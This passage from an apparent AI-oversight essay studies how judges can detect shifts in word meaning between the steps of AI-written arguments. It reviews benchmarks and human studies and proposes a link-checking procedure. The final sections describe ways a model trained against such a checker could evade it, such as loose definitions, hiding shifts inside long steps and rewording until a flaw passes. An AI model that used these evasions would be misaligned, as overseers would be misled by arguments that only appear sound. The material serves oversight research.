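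Singh and colleagues don't name equivocation as one of their types, but the same problem would arise with it. A model could score well on a typical benchmark by flagging every argument that repeats a word that has two meanings, and it would then reject the good argument for putting Marta on the wardens' rota.

### Does a word mean the same in two sentences?

The Word-in-Context task comes closer to what an overseer needs. A model gets two separate sentences that share a word and has to decide whether the word means the same in both. *WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on two new versions of the task. The first has 2,798 pairs of sentences built around 20 words with clearly different senses, such as "java" and "crane". The second has 1,185 pairs built around 924 words, with the finer distinctions that a dictionary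 makes. In both versions, the shared word has the same meaning in about half of the pairs, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

When models explained their reasoning before answering, they averaged 78.5% accuracy on clearly different senses, and 84.9% if they also received a list of the possible senses. On finer distinctions, their average accuracy was at most 71.9% in any setting. This is a concern for oversight because "may serve as a warden" and "has a warden's skills" are much closer in meaning than a programming language and an island.

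The models' main mistake was to report a difference in meaning where the labels had none. With the clearly different senses, an explanation and no list, they recognised 93.5% of the pairs with different meanings but only 66.4% of the pairs with the same meaning. Suppose a long argument reuses its important words 1,000 times, and the meaning really changes in ten of these uses. At those rates, a checker would catch about nine of the ten and wrongly flag more than 330 of the other 990.

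This probably overstates the problem, because the labels are debatable. When people reviewed 140 of the models' apparent errors on the finer distinctions, they thought the model was right in 76 cases. In one disputed pair, "club" referred to a social club in one sentence and a decision-making body in the other. Whether those count as one sense or two depends on the purpose of the distinction. In an argument, the difference matters only if an inference depends on it. Word-in-Context contains no inferences, so a model that does well on it could still be poor at telling which differences matter.

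Zhou and colleagues also had models choose a sense for each sentence separately, then compared the two choices automatically. This raised the smallest Mistral model's score from 61.5% to 82.3% but made little difference to the best large models. The method resembles asking one witness what "qualified" means in step 2 and another what it means in step 3. However, the models chose from a ready-made list of senses, and no such list exists for most terms in a technical report.

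Models have had the opposite problem when they see only one ambiguous sentence. AmbiEnt, a benchmark from 2023, contains pairs of sentences in which the first entails the second on some readings but not on others. When GPT-4 was asked to write out the different readings, people judged only 32% of its attempts correct, compared with 90% of the readings in the benchmark. *Correct-Detect* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, when asked directly whether a sentence from AmbiEnt was ambiguous, recognised between 0% and 21% of the ambiguous cases. They mostly answered as if the sentence had only one reading.

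*Trick or Neat* (2025) found that models also struggle to say whether a sentence is ambiguous after a small change to it. Yet a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity can tell ambiguous sentences from unambiguous ones quite reliably. The model seems to have this information but doesn't use it well in its answers. A monitor might use it instead, though it would flag the word "qualified" in both of the arguments about Marta.

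These studies used different models and different sentences, so their rates aren't comparable. Still, models seem to overlook a second meaning when they see one sentence and to find too many differences when they compare two. If so, an overseer would do better to show a model both uses of a word than to ask whether a single claim is ambiguous. The overseer would then need a way to discard the harmless differences.

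### From a paper to a claim about it

*MISSCI* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) uses real arguments with closely related technical senses. It collects 184 cases in which a false health claim cites a genuine scientific paper. For each gap between paper and claim, a model gets the claim, an accurate statement of what the paper found, and another detail from the paper that undermines the claim. The model must write the false premise that would connect the paper to the claim and identify which of nine fallacies that premise commits.

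In one case, the claim that COVID-19 vaccines inhibit DNA repair is based on a study which found that the virus's spike protein does so. "Spike protein" can mean the virus's own protein or the one that a vaccine causes the body to make. The annotators accepted two labels for the error, ambiguity (the argument doesn't distinguish the two proteins) and false equivalence (it wrongly assumes that they behave alike). They treated these labels as interchangeable more often than any other pair, and models confused them most often. So a test of equivocation shouldn't require a particular label, as long as the judge can say how the meaning changed.

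GPT-4 named an accepted fallacy for 32% of the gaps, and for at least one gap in 57% of the arguments. The figures for LLaMA 2 were 22% and 42%, and it never identified an ambiguity. When the researchers supplied the false premise, GPT-4 named the fallacy correctly about three quarters of the time. When GPT-4 wrote the premise itself, human raters judged that 87% of its attempts with the best prompt would bridge the gap. Writing out the missing premise is more useful to an overseer than naming the fallacy, because a judge can then check the premise.

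*MISSCI* makes the task easier because its summaries pick out the detail that exposes the problem. A second study, *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024), replaced these summaries with passages from the papers themselves. With the prompt that worked best on the passages, GPT-4 Turbo found at least one of the known fallacies in 50% of the arguments, down from 58% with the summaries. Results for newer models on either version are hard to find.

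The researchers also asked models whether the claims were true. Without any evidence, GPT-4 called 4% of the false claims true. When it was given the relevant passages from the misrepresented paper, the rate rose to 27%. It rose from 8% to 44% for Llama 3 8B and from 2% to 39% for GPT-3.5. The models had probably seen some of these claims debunked during training, which would explain why they did so well without evidence. But the result counts against the idea that a judge only needs to see the earlier text, because models that saw it here often took it as support for the altered claim.

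Telling models to look for fallacies doesn't solve this. In preliminary tests, models found fallacies in 85% to 99% of false claims but also in 78% to 99% of true ones.

### What people fail to notice

People can easily miss a changed word if the substitute is similar to the original. In *From Words to Meaning* (1981), Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's, and reading the question aloud didn't prevent the mistake. Almost everyone notices the change if the name in the question is Nixon.

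The Moses illusion suggests that people check only roughly whether a word fits, and accept one that is close enough. "Reduces" could pass for "is associated with" in the same way. A judge has been asked to look for errors, so should do better than people answering the Moses question, who are trying to recall a number. But those people already know the correct name, whereas a judge of one step may never have seen the original claim.

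In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly alter a choice that someone has just made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch immediately in 13% of these trials. Including those who said afterwards that something had seemed wrong raises the figure to at most 26%. Many of the others gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

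Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people to rate how far they agreed with a list of moral statements. A trick with the paper then reversed the meaning of two statements, for example from saying that something should be forbidden to saying it should be permitted. The experimenter next asked people to read some of the statements aloud and explain their views. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had first said.

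This study is closer to oversight than the Moses illusion is, because the change is in a claim's content and the original wording is no longer available for comparison. It also suggests that asking an author to defend a claim may not reveal that the claim has changed. But the participants were explaining their own opinions to a stranger who seemed to have a written record of those opinions, and they had no reason to suspect it. They also weren't deciding whether one statement followed from another.

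*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) later used the same trick with arguments. Participants solved reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. They then evaluated arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. Of those who didn't realise this, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it if their answer had been wrong. So people examine an argument more critically when they think somebody else wrote it, which is a good reason not to let authors judge their own steps. These participants could see the whole argument, though, and the experiments didn't involve a word that changed its meaning.

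### A test with matched arguments

An experiment could measure the missing skill directly by giving two arguments the same final step. In the example of the safety officer, that step would read: "An earlier part of the report shows that Marta is qualified as a fire warden, so Marta can put out a small fire." The arguments would differ only in the earlier part:

- **Sound version:** Marta passed the practical test, which covers all of a warden's skills, so Marta is qualified as a fire warden.
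- **Shifted version:** Marta attended every session, and the rules allow anyone who did so to serve, so Marta is qualified as a fire warden.

Some judges would see only the final step, and others would see the earlier part as well. Each judge would see only one version of any argument, because someone who had read both would know what to look for. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

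| Share of judges who accept the final step | Sound version | Shifted version |
|---|---|---|
| Final step only | 88% | 88% |
| Earlier part as well | 84% | 54% |

The two figures in the first row have to be about equal because those judges read the same text. The 30-point gap in the second row measures how well judges detect the shift when they can see both uses. These judges also accept fewer good arguments, 84% instead of 88%. If the researchers tested only shifted arguments, they couldn't tell whether judges had become better at detecting the shift or just more suspicious of every argument.

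A separate group of judges should accept the earlier part of each shifted argument when they see it alone, since otherwise it contains an ordinary mistake. Experts should confirm that no single meaning of "qualified" makes the whole argument work. Judges who reject an argument should have to say which word changed meaning and how, because a judge might reject the shifted version only out of doubt that fire courses teach much.

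Some of the arguments should instead strengthen a claim between steps, establishing an association in the earlier part and assuming a cause in the final step. The researchers could then vary how similar the two senses are and how many pages separate them. An overseer needs to catch shifts between similar senses that appear pages apart, but benchmarks built on puns test very different senses that appear together.

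With 200 arguments of each kind and one judgement on each, the gap in the second row would be uncertain by up to about ten percentage points in either direction. That sample is large enough to detect a gap of 30 points, but comparing two good methods would take several times as many arguments. The researchers should also run a version in which shifts are rare and nobody warns the judges about them. Judges who know that half the arguments contain a shift will look for one in every argument, and they would have much less reason to do that in real oversight.

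Even then, the test would include only shifts in meaning that the researchers had thought of. A model trained to win debates might find words whose double meanings nobody had considered. To build a second set of arguments, the researchers could reward a model for writing shifts that the judges miss, then have experts check that each shift makes the argument invalid.

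## What checks between steps could a judge afford?

When judges review an argument one step at a time, nobody compares a claim as the argument established it with the same claim as a later step uses it. A judge could check whether the first version entails the second. This is practical because a long argument has far fewer reused claims than pairs of claims.

### The comparison as a procedure

1. Number every claim, and list the evidence or earlier claims that support it.
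2. When a later step uses a claim, cite its number and copy its wording exactly.
3. Write down what the important terms mean where the argument establishes the claim, and what they have to mean where the later step uses it. Two readers do this separately, and each sees only one of the two steps.
4. Compare the two versions for quantity, certainty, scope and causal wording, as well as for the meanings of terms.
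5. If the established version clearly entails the used version, accept the link. If there is any doubt, send the pair to a judge along with both steps. The judge decides whether the later step still works with the established version in place of the used one.

The fourth part is mostly a matter of knowing which direction is safe:

| | Established | Safe to use as | Too strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Most of the valves work | Some of the valves work | All the valves work |
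| Certainty | The pump will probably last ten years | The pump may last ten years | The pump will last ten years |
| Scope | The pump had no faults this year | The pump had no faults in May | The pump has never had a fault |
| Cause | Leaks fell after the repair | Leaks fell | The repair reduced leaks |

Copying claims exactly prevents most strengthening, since a computer can find any change to the original wording. It doesn't prevent equivocation, so the third part needs two readers. Each will tend to choose the meaning that makes their own step work. Ordinary stepwise review misses equivocation for this reason, but here the readers write down the meanings they chose and somebody compares them, which reveals the difference.

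If every step holds with its words spelled out, and each claim as established entails the version that a later step uses, then no drift in meaning is left between the steps. Any remaining fault lies inside a step, where an ordinary judge can look for it. Nobody has to find one meaning for each word that works throughout the argument. At the end, the judge must also compare the final claim with the question the overseer wanted answered.

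### Five links in an argument about a well

Suppose a report recommends that a school drink from its own well:

1. The contractor's invoice shows that workers removed all the mud and leaves from the well in March. So the well is clean.
2. The well is clean. So its water is safe to drink.
3. The pump log shows at least 900 litres for every day in April. So the well supplied at least 900 litres a day in April.
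4. The school has 400 people, and each drinks at most 2 litres a day. So the school needs at most 800 litres of drinking water a day.
5. The well supplies at least 900 litres a day, and the school needs at most 800. So the well can meet the school's need for drinking water.
6. The well's water is safe to drink, and the well can meet the school's need. So the school can stop buying bottled water.

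A judge who saw any one of these steps could reasonably accept it. The argument reuses a claim five times:

| Link | As established | As used | Does the first entail the second? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | The well is clean (free of mud and leaves) | The well is clean (free of anything harmful) | No |
| 3 to 5 | The well supplied at least 900 litres a day in April | The well supplies at least 900 litres a day | No |
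| 4 to 5 | The school needs at most 800 litres a day | The same | Yes |
| 2 to 6 | The water is safe to drink | The same | Yes |
| 5 to 6 | The well can meet the school's need | The same | Yes |

The link from claim 3 to step 5 fails a check of the wording alone, because step 5 drops "in April". If the author had to copy claim 3 exactly, step 5 would argue from the supply in April to the supply all year, and a judge of that step could ask what happens in a dry September.

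The link from step 1 to step 2 would pass a check for exact copying, since both steps contain the words "the well is clean". It fails only when somebody writes down the two meanings of those words. The judge then puts the meaning that step 1 established into step 2, which becomes "workers removed the mud and leaves, so the water is safe to drink", an inference nobody would accept.

Substituting the version that the earlier step established also shows when an apparent equivocation is harmless. In the argument for putting Marta on the wardens' rota, a reader might take "completed the course" to mean that she passed the test, while the earlier step shows only that she attended. The later step still works if she only attended, so the judge accepts the link.

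The conclusion might still be correct, since none of this shows that the water is unsafe or that the well runs dry. The school could check by sending a sample to a laboratory and reading the pump log for the driest month.

### Sixty comparisons instead of 1,225

An argument with 50 claims contains 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs of claims. If its steps reuse earlier claims 60 times, a judge who checks only those reuses has 60 comparisons to make. At five minutes each, that takes five hours, whereas comparing every pair would take about 102. The gap grows with the length of the argument. At the same rate of reuse, an argument with 500 claims would have 600 reuses and 124,750 pairs.

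The saving depends on a complete list of links. If a step relies on a claim it doesn't cite, no one compares the two. A proof assistant prevents this because its kernel accepts only what the proof supplies. When the argument is in ordinary language, the judge of each step has to reject the step if it needs anything its author didn't cite.

False alarms are a bigger cost than time. Suppose the comparison wrongly flags 2% of good links, and these mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a perfectly good argument with 60 links is

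1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 70%.

This false alarm rate is tolerable when a judge reviews the flagged pairs. A good argument produces 1.2 false alarms on average, and the judge needs a few minutes to read each flagged pair with both contexts. If the judge clears nine out of ten false alarms, the chance that a good argument still has an uncleared flag at the end falls to about 11%. Comparing all 1,225 pairs at the same error rate would produce about 24 false alarms.

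In training, rejecting an argument at the first alarm would penalise good arguments for being long. A good argument with 60 links would receive its reward only 30% of the time, compared with 82% for one with 10 links. A model would learn to cite fewer claims and take bigger steps, which are harder to check. To keep wrongful rejections of the longer argument below 5%, the false-alarm rate per link would have to be under one in a thousand. It would be better to penalise the model only for drift that a judge has confirmed.

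Even in review, most alarms will be false if drift is rare. Suppose 100 arguments have 60 links each, and ten of the arguments contain one drift. A comparison that catches 80% of drifts and wrongly flags 2% of good links will raise 8 real alarms and about 120 false ones. With about 15 false alarms for every real one, a judge may start reading the flagged pairs less carefully.

The actual rate may also be higher than 2%. At the error rate of the open models that Zhou and colleagues tested, 60 good links would produce about 20 false alarms. Asking whether the later step still works should remove many of these, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

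### Chains that name their premises

Researchers have already tested part of this procedure on mathematics. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, a model lists each step's premises and checks the step's logic using only those premises. The list should include only the premises needed to verify the step.

Llama 3.1 70B found about 97% of the premises in the researchers' labels, most of which came from another model. At that rate, it would miss about two of 60 links. The researchers also tried asking about every pair of steps separately, which takes more queries and produced a worse list overall. On correct solutions to school problems, the share of premises that GPT-4o found rose from 94% to 99%, but the share of the premises it named that were correct fell from 89% to 75%. It often counted a step as a premise when the dependence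 was only indirect.

Showing the checker only the premises made it more suspicious. With the full solution in view, models tended to mark steps as correct. The researchers paid special attention to "accumulation errors", which are steps that are valid in themselves but rest on a mistaken earlier step. On wrong solutions to school problems, the results were:

| Model and what it saw | Correct steps recognised | Accumulation errors recognised |
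|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full solution | 96% | 13% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, full solution | 97% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 89% | 58% |

These models are old, and current ones probably do much better. The trade-off between catching errors and raising false alarms matters more than the exact scores. Llama's detection of accumulation errors rose almost fivefold, but it then misjudged 11% of correct steps, or about six or seven false alarms in 60 such checks.

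Unlike an accumulation error, drift doesn't depend on a wrong premise. The method finds accumulation errors by tracing each step back to a premise that the model has marked as wrong, but in the argument about the well, claim 1 is correct in the sense that the invoice supports. The checker can find the fault only by comparing step 2 with step 1. It has a fair chance of finding it if it sees the invoice along with the words "the well is clean", but almost none if it sees only those words.

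### Checkers that read the earlier steps

Several newer systems also give the checker access to the earlier steps. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) defines a verifier as a function that takes the problem and all the steps so far, and outputs "yes" if the latest step follows, assuming that the earlier steps are correct. That assumption is harmless when a statement has one meaning, but at step 2 of the argument about the well, the verifier could correctly assume that the well is clean and still interpret "clean" in the wrong sense.

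In *SAFE* (2026), which deals with questions that require several facts, the verifier also gets the source passages. It labels and explains any error and suggests a correction, and the first model then revises the step. Access to the sources would help with drift, because the verifier could look up what the invoice covers.

The backward verifier in *AgentV-RL* (2026) starts from the final answer to a mathematics problem and traces back to check whether the problem and established facts justify it. This order suits the comparison because a reader who starts at the end learns what each claim has to mean before looking up what the argument showed. In the well example, that reader would look in step 1 for evidence that the water is harmless and instead find an invoice for removing mud.

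In *PRISM* (2026), a model numbers the steps of a solution and scores each one, marking down any step that depends on a wrong one. The instructions limit each comment to 12 words and forbid copying the original text. This keeps the output short, but a judge would have to go back to the solution to see which wording the model had compared. For links between claims, quoting both versions of the wording verbatim is worth the extra space.

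Checkers also need to distinguish a claim that doesn't follow from one that is false. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* does this by scoring each derived claim from 0 to 1 on how reliably the preceding claims entail it. If the well does supply 900 litres a day all year, a checker with that information might approve step 5 even though the report hasn't shown it.

A checker could also learn from examples of drift. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) pairs correct chains of reasoning with faulty ones that share the same facts and rules. The structural errors it plants include missing prerequisites, reversed rules, redundant steps and circular dependencies. None of these is a change of meaning, but the same method could pair a sound argument about the well with one that shifts the sense of "clean". But planted errors may be easier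 to catch than natural ones. When GPT-4o checked steps against their premises in solutions to school problems, it was right about 87% of the time if it had planted the errors itself, and 65% if the errors had arisen naturally.

### Argument networks

*What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, an unfinished draft that its author calls outdated, makes a more ambitious proposal. AI systems would write out an entire argument as a network of small steps, under rules about how they may argue. Other systems would predict human reviewers' judgement of each step, so people would rarely have to read one. A scoring function would combine the predictions and penalise networks that break the rules.

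To test the rules, an operator asks one AI system to argue for a claim and another to argue for its opposite. If both score well, the rules leave too much "wiggle room". This test would often expose equivocation. If the rules don't require a definition of "clean", one system can argue from the invoice that the well is clean and its water safe. The other can argue that nobody has tested the water for bacteria, so the school can't call the well clean or its water safe. According to the draft, though, a lack of wiggle room doesn't prove that the conclusions are true, since a scoring function could simply favour one side.

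The original version of the idea would require authors to explain any term that needed explaining and to mark where different steps use a term with the same definition. A checker could use those marks as its list of links between steps. But reviewers would judge each step largely in isolation, so they would have little chance to notice when two steps share a definition but rely on different parts of it.

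The later draft recognises that a reviewer may confidently accept a statement in isolation yet object to the way another step uses it. It therefore suggests that rival AI systems look for questions spanning several steps that would show reviewers where a concept fails. For the well, the question might be "Would you still call the well clean in step 2 if step 1 is all you know about it?" The draft also asks reviewers whether a statement has any plausible interpretation they would disagree with. That question would catch "the well is clean", but also many harmless statements.

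Nobody seems to have built such a network. The proposal assumes accurate predictions of human judgement, including predictions about text that operators may not want to show to people. If reviewers miss a shift in meaning, even perfect predictions of their answers won't reveal it. The rules about definitions and links don't depend on those predictions, and an overseer could adopt them now.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes too

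The debate theories described earlier mostly treat human judgement as the standard of correctness. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) instead study a person who questions one AI system and sometimes makes mistakes.

In the main example, a language model outputs the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before questioning the model, the organiser lists every requirement, for instance that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap. The organiser then draws requirements at random, asks the model for the relevant records and compares them with the originals. One failed check ends the review. The claim stays the same throughout, and a revised answer starts a new review. Clarifying questions don't count as evidence.

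If there are J requirements and the organiser carries out a check correctly with probability at least c, a false claim passes one random check with probability at most 1 − c/J. After n checks, the limit is

(1 − c/J)ⁿ.

With 100 requirements and c = 0.9, it takes 332 checks to bring this below 5%. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is far more than the 20 checks a reviewer can manage. Each further check also gives a true claim another chance to fail, the same problem as the false alarms in 60 links.

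For an argument with 60 links and one drift, the formula gives 199 random comparisons to reach the 5% limit with a reviewer who is right 90% of the time. Checking every link twice takes 120 comparisons and misses the drift only 1% of the time, if the reviewer's mistakes are independent. So when the reviewer can check every link, that is better than drawing links at random. When the argument is too long for that, Zhang and colleagues show how to combine random checks with targeted ones. The reviewer reserves a fixed share of checks for random draws and uses the rest on whatever looks suspicious, and the guarantee depends only on the random checks.

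The advantage of smaller checks depends on how demanding the larger check is. Zhang and colleagues calculate the error limits for one exact check of a matrix multiplication and for five partial checks that take the same total effort. The chance of accepting a false result is at most 6.2% with the exact check and 3.3% with the partial ones, because a person is more likely to make a mistake in the long calculation. If that calculation were half as demanding, the exact check would also meet the 5% target. These figures are based on assumptions about mental effort, not measurements of people.

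Keeping the claim fixed stops a model from switching to a weaker answer unnoticed. It doesn't stop equivocation, because the review process is modelled on the assumption that every statement is definitely true or false from the start. The schedule satisfies this assumption because the organiser has settled what counts as a conflict, including that back-to-back sessions are allowed. Somebody would first have to settle what counts as "clean" for the well to satisfy it too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees cover only the claim as formalised.

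### How the comparison could fail

A model that checks the links may miss the same shifts in meaning that the author missed. If the author treats "clean" and "safe" as the same thing when describing a well, another copy of the same model may too, and the two readers would then write down the same vague meaning. Using models from different companies should help, but Kohli's nine judges amounted to only about two independent votes.

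On hard questions, a weak checker can accept wrong answers more often than right ones. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, without the random checks that the theory requires. On very difficult questions, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong answers unchanged and 25% of the right ones. On somewhat easier questions, where Sonnet was told to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted that answer in 6% to 9% of cases.

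People can audit the checker by reading a random sample of the links it accepted, but this is slow. If a sample of n links contains no drift, the true rate of drift among accepted links is probably below 3/n, at 95% confidence. A clean sample of 100 links is still consistent with a rate of 3%, or almost two missed drifts in every 60-link argument. To show that the checker misses fewer than one drift per ten such arguments, people would have to read about 1,800 links and find no drift, which takes 150 hours at five minutes per link. Planting known shifts is a faster way to find out what the checker misses, though it may overstate how much the checker catches if real shifts are subtler than the planted ones.

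Definitions cause trouble too, because they contain words that need defining. "Free of anything harmful" leaves open whether a little iron in the water counts as harm. Lewis's answer to the pessimist applies here, since the readers need to settle only the differences that could change the verdict on a link. An invoice for removing mud doesn't show that the water is free of harmful substances, whatever one thinks about iron. If a laboratory later found iron, somebody would have to decide whether it counts as harm. People may never agree on what some terms mean, such as "mostly honest". If they can't agree, the judge should list the link as an unproved assumption instead of accepting it.

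The most serious problem would arise if developers trained a model against the comparison, because the model might learn to avoid only the drifts that the checker catches. For example, it could define "clean" as "in good condition for a well", which is loose enough to fit both steps. It could also move the shift inside a single long step, where there is no link to compare.

If a checker misses 20% of drifts and the author may submit five independent rewordings, at least one gets through 67% of the time. Detailed feedback makes it easier to get one through. The guarantees that Zhang and colleagues prove cover only a single review of a fixed claim, not repeated rounds of revision. They also require a limit on mistakes that holds for whatever the AI system might say, including accurate answers worded so that they are hard to check. A checker's average success in tests doesn't establish such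 a limit.

Some countermeasures take fairly little effort. A developer could require every repair to add evidence or weaken a claim, and show a human judge both the rejected and repaired versions whenever a repair only changes the wording. Judges could replace a term with its full definition and treat the definition as too loose if the later step doesn't follow from it. For example, "The well is in good condition for a well, so its water is safe to drink" fails this test. The developer could also have a group of reviewers whose judgments are never used in training read a sample of links from each stage. If the checker flags fewer links while these reviewers find as much drift as before, the model is learning to get past the checker.
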